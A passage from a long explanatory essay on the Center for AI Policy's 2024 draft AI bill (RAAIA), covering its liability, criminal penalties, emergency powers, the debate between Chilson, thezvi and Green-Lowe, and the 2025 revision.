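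The bill would also have made it much easier to win a lawsuit against an AI developer. Liability was strict, as in the group's 2023 proposal. It was also joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. If a developer and a smaller company using its model jointly caused $100 million of damage, and the smaller company went bankrupt, the developer could owe all of it. Private citizens and the government could both sue, and courts could add punitive damages to compensation.

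The bill made an exception for honest ("bona fide") errors. But a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model was open source, or that nobody could have foreseen the model would be misaligned. Thezvi, who favors strict liability in principle, thought the drafters had set liability about as high as they sanely could and had probably gone too far.

### Crimes and sentences

The bill would have made certain violations felonies, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Less serious violations would have been misdemeanors, punishable by six months to a year in jail and a fine.

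| Offense | State of mind | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order | The person fails to take steps within their power to comply | Felony |
| Training after the agency has refused a permit | The person defies the refusal | Felony |
| Breaking the conditions of a permit | Knowing | Felony |
| Making false statements in an application | Knowing | Felony |
| Promising safety precautions without meaning to take them | Fraudulent | Felony |
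| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | None listed by thezvi | Misdemeanor |
| Failing to meet a requirement | Reckless | Misdemeanor |
| Submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Knowing | Misdemeanor |
| Lowering a model's benchmark score to avoid scrutiny | Intentional | Misdemeanor |

The long sentences were for people who acted knowingly, which prosecutors would have had to prove. Thezvi therefore expected that only people who deserved prison would fear it. He agreed that ten years was often too much for an engineer who ignored a permit's conditions, and hoped that prosecutors would pursue the managers instead, though the bill did not guarantee this.

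Some of the bill's classifications of crimes are odd. Deliberately making a model do badly on a safety test would have been only a misdemeanor, even though it is much like lying on an application. Thezvi thought it had to be a felony.

Chilson reported that the act would also have made it a crime for agency staff to "willfully and intentionally" refuse to perform their duties under it. A future Administrator's staff would therefore have risked prosecution if they quietly stopped enforcing the law. Separate provisions would have protected whistleblowers.

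### Emergency powers

The Administrator could act without waiting for the president. According to Chilson, the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months on their own authority. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. The two numbers could both be correct if an order could last six months but needed the president's approval after two, in which case the Administrator could act alone for only two months.

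The president could also declare an emergency because of an AI-related risk to national security. The government could then suspend permits, order developers to stop work or take precautions, restrict access to hardware, seize model weights, or impose a general moratorium on frontier AI. It could also take any other action, consistent with the act, that the Administrator thought necessary to prevent an imminent major security risk.

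Officials could have used force to carry out these orders. The passages Chilson quoted mention guards "physically removing any unauthorized persons" from facilities and the government "taking full possession and control" of places or equipment. Chilson wrote that officials could seize or destroy hardware and software and call on the FBI and the U.S. Marshals for help.

A presidential emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. Congress could also pass a law to end it sooner, but the president could veto that law, so the one-year expiry was the most important limit in practice. A developer with no income from its main products and no access to its hardware for a year might not survive, even if the emergency turned out to be a false alarm.

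Thezvi disliked states of emergency but could not think of an alternative. He argued that if an AI system were about to cause a catastrophe, no one would want the president to wait for Congress to pass a law, and a president would probably act with or without clear authority. This is a strong argument for some power to stop a particular system quickly, but a weaker one for a year-long moratorium on every developer.

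### What Congress and the courts could do

The drafters expected the technology to change faster than Congress could legislate, so they let the agency rewrite many of the bill's definitions and thresholds. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a copy of thezvi's post on the forum LessWrong, called section 6 of the bill a "one-way ratchet". The agency could make permits harder to get almost at will, but had to make formal findings before making them easier to get. It could also give the public less notice of new rules than agencies normally give.

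Under the Congressional Review Act, major rules normally wait 60 days before they take effect, and Congress can cancel a rule by passing a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. After a cancellation, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorizes it. One of the RAAIA's two changes to this procedure would have let the Administrator skip the waiting period if delay would increase a major security risk. Congress could still have canceled the rule afterwards, so Chilson overstated the change when he wrote that the bill tried to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act.

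His complaint fits the second change better. A new rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20 percent. If Congress canceled a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could reissue it with an $800,000 fine, and Congress would have to pass another resolution to stop it. Even thezvi, who defended most of the bill, called this "clearly shenanigans" and wanted the drafters to remove it.

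Another clause addressed the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which judges may strike down an agency's rule on a matter of great economic or political importance if Congress did not clearly authorize it. The Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit federal regulation of greenhouse gases from power plants. The drafters wrote that Congress intended to give the agency broad authority over AI risks and that courts should interpret the act broadly.

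The RAAIA would also have made the agency's stricter rules hard to challenge. Courts usually overturn a rule if the agency acted unreasonably or failed to explain itself. Under the RAAIA, a court could not weaken or set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion without "clear and convincing evidence" either that doing so would not pose major security risks or that the Administrator had exceeded the authority in the act. A company challenging a badly reasoned rule would have to prove that the country would be safe without it, which is very difficult for a technology that nobody fully understands. Proving that the Administrator had exceeded that authority would also be hard, because the act required judges to read it broadly. Rules that loosened the requirements did not have this protection.

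Most large laws have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. Under the RAAIA's clause, the rest of the act would have stayed in force unless that was "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. The clause also provided that courts "should amend" an unconstitutional part, rather than simply remove it, to reduce those risks as far as the Constitution allows.

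If a court had ruled that requiring a permit to publish model weights violated freedom of speech, an ordinary severability clause would have removed only that permit and left the other three. Under the RAAIA, the court would have tried to write a narrower permit, perhaps one that covered only weights that could help someone build a weapon. Thezvi thought this was good law because it respects Congress's intent. But American judges generally refuse to write new statutory text, which they regard as Congress's job, so this part of the clause might have had little effect.

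The draft also had at least one apparent cross-reference error. Section 6 refers to the emergency powers in section 11, which covers appeals, but those powers are in section 16.

### One training run under the bill

Suppose that the RAAIA has become law and a company wants to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run will take about six months:

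6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds

The planned run would use more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The company expects a model well short of the frontier, so the system starts in the medium tier. The company files the forms for its chips and registers its training plan, but it doesn't need approval to begin. Managers who recklessly fail to meet one of these requirements risk a misdemeanor conviction.

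In the first two monthly tests, the model's best benchmark scores are 45 and 65 percent, and training continues. After the third month, it scores 82 percent on one benchmark. The company must now report the result and stop training halfway through the run. If it tampers with the test to get a score below 80, the people responsible commit a misdemeanor. If it reports the score but keeps training, it is improving a frontier model without a permit, which is also a misdemeanor.

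The company stops and applies for permits to use its hardware, continue training and keep the half-trained weights it already has. It can apply for the deployment permit later. Knowingly making a false statement in the application is a felony, and deliberately leaving out something important is a misdemeanor.

Three judges then have 60 days to decide. The chips can't continue the run during that time, so the company loses 1.44 million hours of chip time, worth about $2.9 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. The judges might approve the run on condition that it stays below 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone who knowingly exceeded that limit would commit a felony. In this example they refuse, because the company can't explain why the model improved so quickly.

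The company can appeal to the Appeals Board and then to court, but it has no permit while it waits. If its chief executive restarts the run anyway, that is a felony with a sentence of ten to 25 years. The case is simple to prosecute because the refusal is in writing and the agency can demand the company's records and compel its employees to testify. An engineer who knows about the refusal and restarts the machines could face the same charge.

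If the Administrator also believed that the model posed an imminent major security risk, the agency could issue an emergency order to stop. Ignoring the order would be a second felony. After a presidential declaration, officials could seize the weights and take control of the data center. If the model later harmed people, they could sue the company without proving that it was careless.

The company would have risked much less by never applying. If it had kept training after the third month without applying for a permit, its managers would have faced a misdemeanor charge and at most a year in jail for the same computation. Thezvi noticed this gap and disliked that it gave managers who expected a refusal a good reason not to apply.

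## How critics and supporters described the 2024 draft

Most of the public argument about the RAAIA came in two bursts. In April 2024, people debated it on social media and blogs after the Center for AI Policy announced the draft. Around the start of July, the libertarian magazine Reason published an attack on it, and the center's director wrote a letter in reply.

### The first objections

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the draft an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means requiring permission before speech, and American courts are much more hostile to it than to punishment afterwards. If publishing a model counts as speech, some of the permits would have been very hard to defend in court. The objection applies much better to the weights permit than to the hardware permit, because putting a model's weights online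 is a lot like publishing a text and running a data center is not.

Duffield made none of these distinctions in the post that thezvi quoted. Without addressing the law, thezvi complained that critics of this kind "cry wolf all the time". He wanted someone to say which bills a court would throw out, which were doubtful and which were legal but unworkable, preferably with probabilities. He also thanked the people who cry wolf, because others do keep proposing terrible laws.

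Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, objected to the severability clause, which covered what judges should do if part of the act was unconstitutional. He wrote that it "almost literally" said AI was too scary to follow the Constitution and that courts therefore couldn't strike the law down. He was wrong, because under the clause, judges were to repair an invalid part only as far as the Constitution permitted. But the drafters invited the reaction by opening the clause with a warning that "even a short interruption" in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm, which sounds like an attempt to frighten the judge. Thezvi had skipped the clause as boilerplate until Mittelsteadt pointed it out. He disliked it too at first, then changed his mind.

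The commentator Jeremiah Johnson thought the draft was so incompetent that it would only hurt the cause of regulating AI. Thezvi suspected Johnson of saying this in the hope of making it true. To check, Thezvi gave the bill, without sharing his own opinion, to an acquaintance with a record of getting things done in politics outside AI. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake because an existing one would have an easier time with logistics and enforcement.

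One unnamed acquaintance's opinion isn't much evidence, and a commenter on thezvi's post disagreed sharply. The commenter estimated that the draft contained at least 50 measures without precedent in federal law. Trying them all at once, the commenter argued, was like writing a first recipe from scratch, where the result is a mess and the cook can't tell which ingredient caused it.

Good drafting wouldn't have answered Johnson, since even a well-written bill can damage a cause. Someone posting on a forum popular with AI safety researchers had a similar worry on the day of the announcement. The poster thought that promoting a bill with no sponsors made the field look bad and might make politicians less willing to consider such ideas, though it was at least honest.

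Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Reason also lists as a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, was the harshest critic. On April 9 he called the RAAIA "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his policy career. He wrote that it should "SLAM the Overton window shut", meaning he hoped the draft would push the whole approach outside the range of policies that people in politics treat as respectable. He also described the bill as a jobs program for "doomers who want to regulate math".

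That last phrase did not impress thezvi, but he credited Chilson for quoting the part of the bill he objected to most, section 6, on the agency's power to make rules. Thezvi had relied on Google's Gemini to assess that section, and Gemini's answer was that its provisions for congressional review kept a balance of power. Chilson was right to look more closely, because section 6 contained the 20 percent clause on reissuing rejected rules, which thezvi eventually wanted to delete.

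### The draft's defenders

Thezvi still thought the RAAIA was a serious and thoughtful model bill, and he supported much of what alarmed Chilson. In his view, any sane system would monitor the hardware for large training runs, impose stricter requirements on developers as models became more capable, and require a permit above some level of capability. Above a higher level, it would refuse permission until somebody found a way to build such models safely. He also wanted criminal penalties for people who openly defied the rules.

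He was less confident about the agency's broad discretion, but thought Congress was too slow to make detailed decisions about a fast-moving threat. He argued that voters could punish a president who abused the emergency powers. That check is weak for a company shut down by emergency order three years before the next election.

Most of the remaining argument, he thought, should be about price, meaning how much the law would demand of developers and how soon. He found several of the draft's prices too high. Others were missing, because the drafters had left them to the new agency. Some of his objections were to the machinery itself:

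- He disliked scoring applications. An official who gives a plan seven points out of ten leaves the company guessing about what would have been enough, and he thought the method was open to abuse. He wanted firm safety requirements instead.
- One criterion for deployment was a plan to keep the system out of places without adequate AI safety laws. If a developer's precautions were good enough, he argued, its users should be able to live anywhere.
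- He considered any application fee large enough to matter "an outrageous fee".
- In place of the 20 percent clause, he wanted agencies to tell Congress when a new rule might resemble one it had rejected, so that Congress could send it straight back.

On open models, thezvi thought compromise was impossible because supporters of open weights want anyone to be able to do anything with a model, while the bill was meant to restrict what people could do with the most dangerous ones. He told readers who saw little risk of catastrophe to oppose any version of the bill. Disagreement about that risk is probably the main source of the dispute. Someone who expects the next generation of models to be ordinary software will see a permit as censorship or red tape, however well the bill is drafted.

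Thezvi went too far when he concluded that opponents objected "exactly because the bill is well written" and would do its job. He had just agreed with Chilson that one clause was indefensible, and he had found many other faults himself. He also thought the draft had made such a law much more likely, but three months later the draft still had no sponsor in Congress.

When Thezvi asked on Twitter for other people to read the bill, only Jules Robins did, and Thezvi published the result. Robins would have been "thrilled" to see Congress adopt something like the draft after a lot more work, but mostly worried that it was too weak. Robins thought the system depended heavily on senior officials who believed in its purpose, and that confidentiality rules could hinder the agency's own deputy administrator for the public interest. A recent Google paper had also suggested that developers might be able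 to train a frontier model without gathering specialized chips in one place, in which case the agency could miss the run. Robins saw the potential for overreach, but doubted that anyone could design a narrower law that would cope with so many unknowns.

Some readers in AI safety forums wanted the draft to go further. One asked for heavier penalties and a firmer line against publishing the weights of dangerous models. Another complained that the draft ignored other countries, and wrote that supporters should be clear about the core goal, which they gave as "to destroy innovative capacity, in AI, in general, globally". That quotation would have been useful to opponents, but the reader admitted to not having read the bill, and was criticizing it for failing to pursue that goal abroad. In its own announcement, the Center for AI Policy promised a law that would continue "fostering technological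 innovation".

Another defense was that the draft did not need to pass soon. One commenter argued that if an AI disaster made Congress willing to act, the group would have a serious bill ready, whereas a watered-down bill would have made it look like any other lobbyist. Green-Lowe similarly wrote a year later that the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer when politicians panicked about AI in the spring of 2023, and that he wanted to be ready for the next opportunity. On this view, the lack of a sponsor was not a major failure. But critics had some reason to worry about the plan, since frightened legislators in a hurry are the least likely to remove a bad clause.

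### Chilson's case against the movement

After discussing the draft in his article for Reason, Chilson turned to the people behind it. He first praised effective altruism for bringing careful measurement to charity, then wrote that AI had exposed a flaw in the movement, a powerful faction of doomsayers. Many in that faction had adopted longtermism, the view that the lives of future people matter about as much as the lives of people now. Because human extinction would prevent a practically unlimited number of future lives, longtermists can place enormous value on making it less likely, even if the risk is already tiny.

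Chilson cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations concerned with dangerous AI, as an example of where this leads. MIRI had recently said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Chilson conceded that every movement has extremists, citing the Unabomber and the climate protesters of Just Stop Oil. But he thought the radicals in effective altruism were unusually prominent and had hundreds of millions of dollars behind them. He said extremists publish manifestos but rarely propose legislation "exposing just how far they're willing to go". In his view, the RAAIA and California's SB 1047 both did this.

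Some of this is right. The draft gave far more detail than a manifesto would about what its authors would put into law. They published it voluntarily, and Green-Lowe answered the article by urging Congress to pass the bill rather than calling it a thought experiment. The tie to effective altruism was also real, since Green-Lowe has described himself as an effective altruist for 15 years.

Chilson's example weakens his conclusion, though. MIRI wanted frontier development to stop everywhere, but the RAAIA would have let American companies continue building frontier models if they got permits, so it can't show how far MIRI was willing to go. At most it showed how far the Center for AI Policy would go, and even that is uncertain, because the draft may have been a starting point for negotiation. On its page for the draft, the center invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of the text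 and offered to help adapt it for people with different needs.

### Checking the claims against the bill

Green-Lowe called the article "deeply misleading" in his letter of July 8. He disputed three of Chilson's main factual claims and ignored two others.

| Subject | Chilson in Reason | Green-Lowe's letter | Who was closer to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | The agency would govern it | The bill explicitly exempts it | Green-Lowe on the effect, neither on the wording |
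| Open-source users | Projects must identify and track all of them | False | Neither |
| Emergency shutdown | The Administrator alone could order one for six months | Orders lapse after two months unless the president approves | Probably Green-Lowe |
| One-way ratchet | The agency could tighten rules more easily than loosen them | No reply | Chilson |
| Undeclared chips | Trading or moving even one is a crime | No reply | Chilson, but he left out intent |

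**Weather forecasting.** A place on the fast-track list isn't an exemption, but most forecasters would probably have had nothing to file anyway. Suppose one trains a model for four weeks (2.4 million seconds) on 32 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

32 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which any duties began. The forecaster would have needed roughly 1,000 chips to reach that level in the same time. Chilson's phrase "from weather forecasting to weapons" was technically defensible, because a large enough weather model did come under the agency, but it gave readers a false idea of whom the bill would mainly affect.

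The draft required permits only for high-concern systems, so the great majority of open-source projects would never have needed one. Chilson wrote as if every open-source project would have to know its users. He made the same mistake when he wrote that companies must get permits "before developing software".

He was closer to the truth about the few open models that did need a permit. The draft did not strictly require tracking users, but it seemed to thezvi that most of the clause on open-source systems tested whether a supposedly open system would be acceptable if it weren't really open. A project that let anonymous users download a high-concern model would have struggled to get approval, and Green-Lowe's points about fees and fair treatment don't address that.

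Chilson said the Administrator could close the industry for six months "on his own authority", while Green-Lowe said the Administrator's own orders were limited to two months. Neither man quoted the relevant clause. Green-Lowe is the better guide to it because he was responsible for writing the bill, though he also had an obvious interest in defending it. If he described the limit correctly, Chilson was wrong about the six months.

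Neither Green-Lowe nor Chilson mentioned the longer period, the year for which a president could declare an emergency. A reader of Green-Lowe's letter would have thought that presidential approval was the safeguard, when it also gave access to the most drastic powers in the bill. Chilson described those powers at length, including the seizure of hardware, but did not say how long they could last, and the correct number would have strengthened his article.

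Chilson was right that the draft was a one-way ratchet, making rules easier to tighten than to loosen. Its limits on court challenges to stricter rules added to this effect. Thezvi's first instinct was that a judge would not take those limits seriously, though Gemini thought courts would respect them.

Green-Lowe later defended the agency's power to rewrite technical definitions, arguing that today's methods might be outdated in two years and irrelevant in five. That is a good reason to let officials change the rules quickly, but it doesn't justify making rules harder to loosen than to tighten, since new evidence might show that a class of models is safer than anyone expected. A supporter could argue that a rule that is too loose is the worse error, because it might permit an irreversible disaster, while one that is too strict causes expense and delay. The argument has some force, but officials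 could use it to justify almost any restriction.

**Undeclared chips.** Chilson quoted the bill's list of covered transactions, and Green-Lowe didn't dispute it. The claim that anyone who moved a chip without the form "will have committed a crime" is less certain. The nearest offense that thezvi describes is the misdemeanor of recklessly failing to meet a requirement. He mentions further criminal provisions without describing them, so the bill may have had a separate offense for chips. If it didn't, a warehouse worker who had no idea that a box contained covered chips would probably not have been guilty.

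The group narrowed this rule in its 2025 revision. Green-Lowe described the narrower version as a modest reporting duty for wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. It would no longer have covered someone who gave a single chip to a friend. He didn't say whether criticism like Chilson's had prompted the change.

Within weeks of the exchange, the group was also asking Congress for less. Green-Lowe had told Reason's readers that it was crucial for Congress to pass the RAAIA swiftly. Sixteen days later, on July 24, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) said the group hoped to build consensus on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. The reason the group gave was that an election was coming and Congress had few working days left, though the timing makes the plan look like a retreat.

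### How much the press covered it

The draft received little press coverage. Politico Pro, a subscription service for people who work in policy, covered the announcement on April 9, and this appears to have been the only news report of the launch. It reported Green-Lowe's statement that the group had held around 80 meetings on Capitol Hill to discuss the draft, plus four briefings for congressional staff. By spring 2025 the group counted 46 press appearances, but that total covered all its work since 2023.

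Politico had introduced the group to a wider audience shortly before the launch, in Brendan Bordelon's article *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. The article covered the Center for AI Policy and the similarly named Center for AI Safety, which later sponsored SB 1047. Each had spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. This was far less than the hundreds of millions that Chilson mentioned, but the groups' funders included organizations backed by a co-founder of Facebook and a co-founder of Skype.

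Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy wanted permits for "high-risk" systems and a power to pause AI projects in a clear emergency, so the main ideas of the RAAIA were in the news before the draft was. He presented them as part of the two groups' message to Washington, not as evidence of a hidden program. The critics in his article thought the talk of extinction was a smokescreen that would head off regulation, burden smaller AI firms and distract politicians from job losses and discrimination. Chilson, by contrast, feared that the people warning of extinction would bring about far too much regulation.

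In an opinion article in Reason, Chilson presented the draft as evidence of what a whole faction of effective altruism wanted. According to the subheading, the bills would "reveal the extreme measures" that the movement's "AI doomsayers" supported. Politico had already used "doomsayers" in a headline, so some of the vocabulary came from reporters. The anonymous website that credited the RAAIA to three senators made the opposite mistake, giving its readers no reason to connect the draft with an advocacy movement.

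## What a model bill can show about a movement's aims

Chilson treated the RAAIA as evidence of what a whole faction wanted. Whether he was right depends on why groups write model bills and who supports them, as well as on the text itself. Journalists and political scientists have studied both questions for years, mostly because of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mainly conservative state legislators and corporations founded in 1973.

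### ALEC and the copied bills

In ALEC's task forces, legislators and company representatives vote on model bills, which the legislators can then introduce in their own states. Outsiders rarely saw the drafts until July 2011, when the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group critical of ALEC, published a leaked collection of more than 800. Anyone could then compare them with state laws on subjects from voter identification to self-defense.

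In 2019, reporters at USA Today and the Arizona Republic, working with the Center for Public Integrity, used software to compare nearly a million bills with model bills from many groups. They found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of those became law. Software like this misses bills that borrow an idea from a model bill but reword the text.

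In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators relied on ALEC's model bills most when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathized with business.

Members of Congress have more staff than most state legislators, and professional drafters to write their bills, so a model bill is less useful to them. But Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI. Even so, in May 2025 he was still explaining to potential donors why his group's legislation had no powerful sponsor.

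ALEC's leaked drafts were good evidence of what its members wanted, because the members had voted on them and had not expected the public to read them. But a draft did not reveal the aims of every member. In 2012, after the killing of Trayvon Martin drew attention to the "stand your ground" self-defense laws that ALEC had promoted, Coca-Cola quit and said it had joined to fight taxes on food and drink. The RAAIA is weaker evidence of what the AI safety movement wants, because no assembly of safety groups voted on it and it was written for publication.

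### Four readings of a draft

A model bill may describe the law its drafters sincerely want and would pass if they had the votes. If so, their private letters and internal plans should contain the same demands, and those demands should not change with the audience.

Alternatively, the draft may be an opening offer, like a union's demand for a 10 percent raise when it would settle for five. The best evidence would be a record, written before the negotiation, of the lesser terms its authors would accept. Without one, an observer can look at which provisions they give up and how quickly.

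Some authors write model bills so that legislators can adopt sections separately. For example, a legislator might want the rules on chips but not the permits. If such a draft succeeds, parts of it should appear in other bills, preferably in the same words.

A group may also publish a bill mainly to get attention or raise money. Such a group would work more with reporters and donors than with committee staff, and would drop the bill once the coverage ended.

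A group can have several of these motives at once. It may sincerely want everything in its draft, expect to get only part of it, and also describe the draft in a grant application. A draft can also be milder than what the group wants, if the group has already cut it down to what it thinks legislators will tolerate. Critics easily miss this possibility because a bill without a sponsor looks as if nobody has had to compromise on it.

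### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The Center for AI Policy wrote its model bill twice, for two political situations, which makes its priorities easier to identify. It released the second version, the RAIA, on April 29, 2025, a few months after Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress. Green-Lowe called this version more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

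| Subject | RAAIA, 2024 | RAIA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Duties start at 10²⁴ FLOP; permits for the most capable or dangerous systems | Exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and makers of narrow systems |
| Permission | Officials score applications for four kinds of permit | Private auditors certify the safeguards before officials issue a deployment permit |
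| Chips | A registry that covers the transfer of even one high-performance chip | Reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialized chips in a quarter |
| Private lawsuits | Strict liability | A stated standard of care; groups can sue if they have lost at least $1 billion |

Under the main procedure described in the Center for AI Policy's (2025) announcement, independent auditors would check whether a frontier system had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. Green-Lowe argued that outside evaluators had little bargaining power as long as companies invited them voluntarily. A company could give them too little time, or a prototype instead of the finished model. If the office could block a release because of a poor audit, the company would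 have a reason to cooperate. As in financial auditing, an auditor who depends on a client for repeat business might go easy on it. The office's review was meant to catch inadequate audits.

The spending exemption was a very large concession. At the price and chip speed assumed in the earlier example, $2 per hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, $1 billion buys 500 million hours of chip time:

(5 × 10⁸) × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

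That is about 700 times the level at which the RAAIA's duties began. The 70-billion-parameter model from that example would have cost around $9 million to train, so its developer would not have had to pass an audit unless it also spent heavily on other models. The comparison is rough, because a developer's training budget may also pay for salaries, data and failed experiments.

The new right to sue was narrow too. The victims of the $100 million accident in the earlier example would not have qualified, although they might have been able to sue under existing law. The federal government could still have sued on the public's behalf, and liability remained joint and several.

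Both versions had the same main structure, with a new federal office, permission before release, monitoring of hardware, broader liability and emergency powers. The RAIA also provided compensation for innocent parties caught up in an emergency order. The group listed criminal liability among the bill's main features in 2024, but its 2025 announcement did not mention criminal penalties. The bill itself may have become milder, or the group may only have described it more tactfully.

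When a group rewrites a bill for a less friendly audience, the provisions it keeps show its priorities better than any single draft does. By that test, the Center for AI Policy cared a great deal about the government's power to block a dangerous release, and much less about scoring systems or small transfers of chips. Chilson was therefore objecting to the core of the group's program when he raised the alarm about permits and emergency powers, although some of the details he quoted were easier for the group to give up.

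### Which reading fits

The Center for AI Policy presented its text mainly as a set of options and said it was "flexible" about having its name on any compromise bill. For offices that found the RAIA too much, it offered three "bite-sized" policies, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models. It also endorsed about a dozen bills by other people, including the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for labs that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. According to Green-Lowe, no other organization was listed as endorsing that act.

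It is harder to show that any lawmaker used provisions from the RAIA. Green-Lowe said three congressional offices had accepted the group's edits to their own bills, including stronger powers for a safety office. He would not name the offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't check his claim. The FRONTIER Act of 2026 has a provision similar to the RAIA's audits. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). But many people had proposed independent audits by then, including Altman in 2023, and nothing on the record connects the provision to the RAIA.

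The evidence that the draft was a publicity exercise is weak. By May 2025 the group had counted 406 meetings with congressional offices and 46 press appearances, and it had rewritten the bill long after the press lost interest. The group also wanted to change the debate. Green-Lowe wrote that he was trying to move the Overton window by promoting the most effective legislation that Congress would still listen to. He called the draft a "proof of concept" that gave policymakers something specific to discuss.

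Green-Lowe suggested that the RAIA was weaker than its drafters wanted, whereas an opening offer is usually stronger. He wrote that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than mandatory audits, if governments could enact and enforce one. But when his group raised a ban or pause with congressional staffers, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He chose a "marginally helpful policy" with some chance of progress over the best possible policy with almost no chance.

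This is better evidence for the critics than anything in the RAAIA. The group's director thought a halt would be safer than his own bill. He also wrote that the RAIA would help the government prepare for one, since officials would already know who owned the chips and have hired people who understood them. He denied advocating a pause and said only that the government should be able to impose one. A skeptic could reasonably reply that this distinction depends on trusting future officials.

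Green-Lowe's account also weakens the critics' favorite premise, that the draft was free of compromise. He says the RAIA was already a compromise with what staffers would listen to. But he was writing in 2025, and the authors may have held back less a year earlier. The evidence best fits a sincere program that was shortened for Congress and offered in pieces.

### What other safety groups proposed

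The critics' best case is that a model bill shows what its backers would like, because they write it before anyone can make them cut it. A bill that has passed through committees, amendments and a governor's office mainly shows what they could get. This argument doesn't require the Center for AI Policy to be typical in every respect. If several groups independently write similar drafts, the similarity is some evidence of the movement's aims.

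Some advocacy groups agreed on licensing. On June 17, 2024, between the RAAIA's launch and Chilson's article, the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, called for licenses for the most advanced general-purpose AI. Its *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) also proposed a central federal authority, independent audits and strict liability for the most advanced systems. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe and a net benefit to the public before releasing it, and auditors could prohibit a release.

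The institute's suggested thresholds were in one respect much broader than the RAAIA's. A model would need an audit and a license for distribution if it exceeded any one of several limits, for example 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 billion parameters or 2 trillion tokens of training data. The 70-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens passes under the first two limits but exceeds the third. So would a tiny model with 1 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens:

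6 × 10⁹ × (3 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a fiftieth of the computation that triggered the RAAIA's lightest duties. The numbers were examples, and the institute wanted lighter rules for less capable systems. Its license also applied to distributing a model, so a company could have trained one without permission. Still, a critic who read both documents could fairly say that the Center for AI Policy was not alone in wanting companies to get permission.

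Other groups wanted different things. MIRI sought a worldwide shutdown of frontier development. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is not related to the Center for AI Policy, was sponsoring SB 1047, a state bill without a permit requirement. By Green-Lowe's account, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focused on more moderate measures in Congress, such as funding for voluntary standards and for computers for academics. In 2025 the Secure AI Project helped with state transparency bills, while PauseAI US campaigned for a treaty banning AI that matches or exceeds people. Supporters of transparency bills and supporters of a ban may share a fear of catastrophe, but one group's draft can't show what all of them would do about it.

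Critics have good grounds for saying that licensing the most powerful models was a common idea among AI safety advocates in 2023 and 2024. Gladstone's plan and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues also support this. Critics have much weaker grounds for attributing the RAAIA's long prison sentences, year of emergency powers or limits on judges to the movement. Those came from one group's lawyers and researchers, and even people who liked the draft disagreed with parts of it.

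### Funding and closure

Advocates can also answer that the Center for AI Policy was small, even for an AI safety group. Four volunteers without political experience launched it in June 2023, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. It reported spending $483,720 on lobbying from December 2023 to early 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying. Green-Lowe put Meta's lobbying spending in 2024 at $24 million.

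The Center for AI Policy got its money mostly from individuals, several of whom had made fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It did not publish their names, so outsiders could not tell whose views it represented. It did say that it took no money from companies that build AI and that its seed money came through an organization sponsored by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Bordelon had named two funders for the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety together: Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backed, and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work. Readers could easily assume that both organizations funded both groups. In 2025 Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy's request for money.

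Tallinn's grants give some idea of the group's standing. In a round in the second half of 2024, his advisers recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, 1.5 percent of the roughly $19 million total, and $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, more than five times as much, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Thezvi, who had defended much of the RAAIA, was one of the advisers. The $288,000 would have paid for about two months of the group's spending at its 2025 rate.

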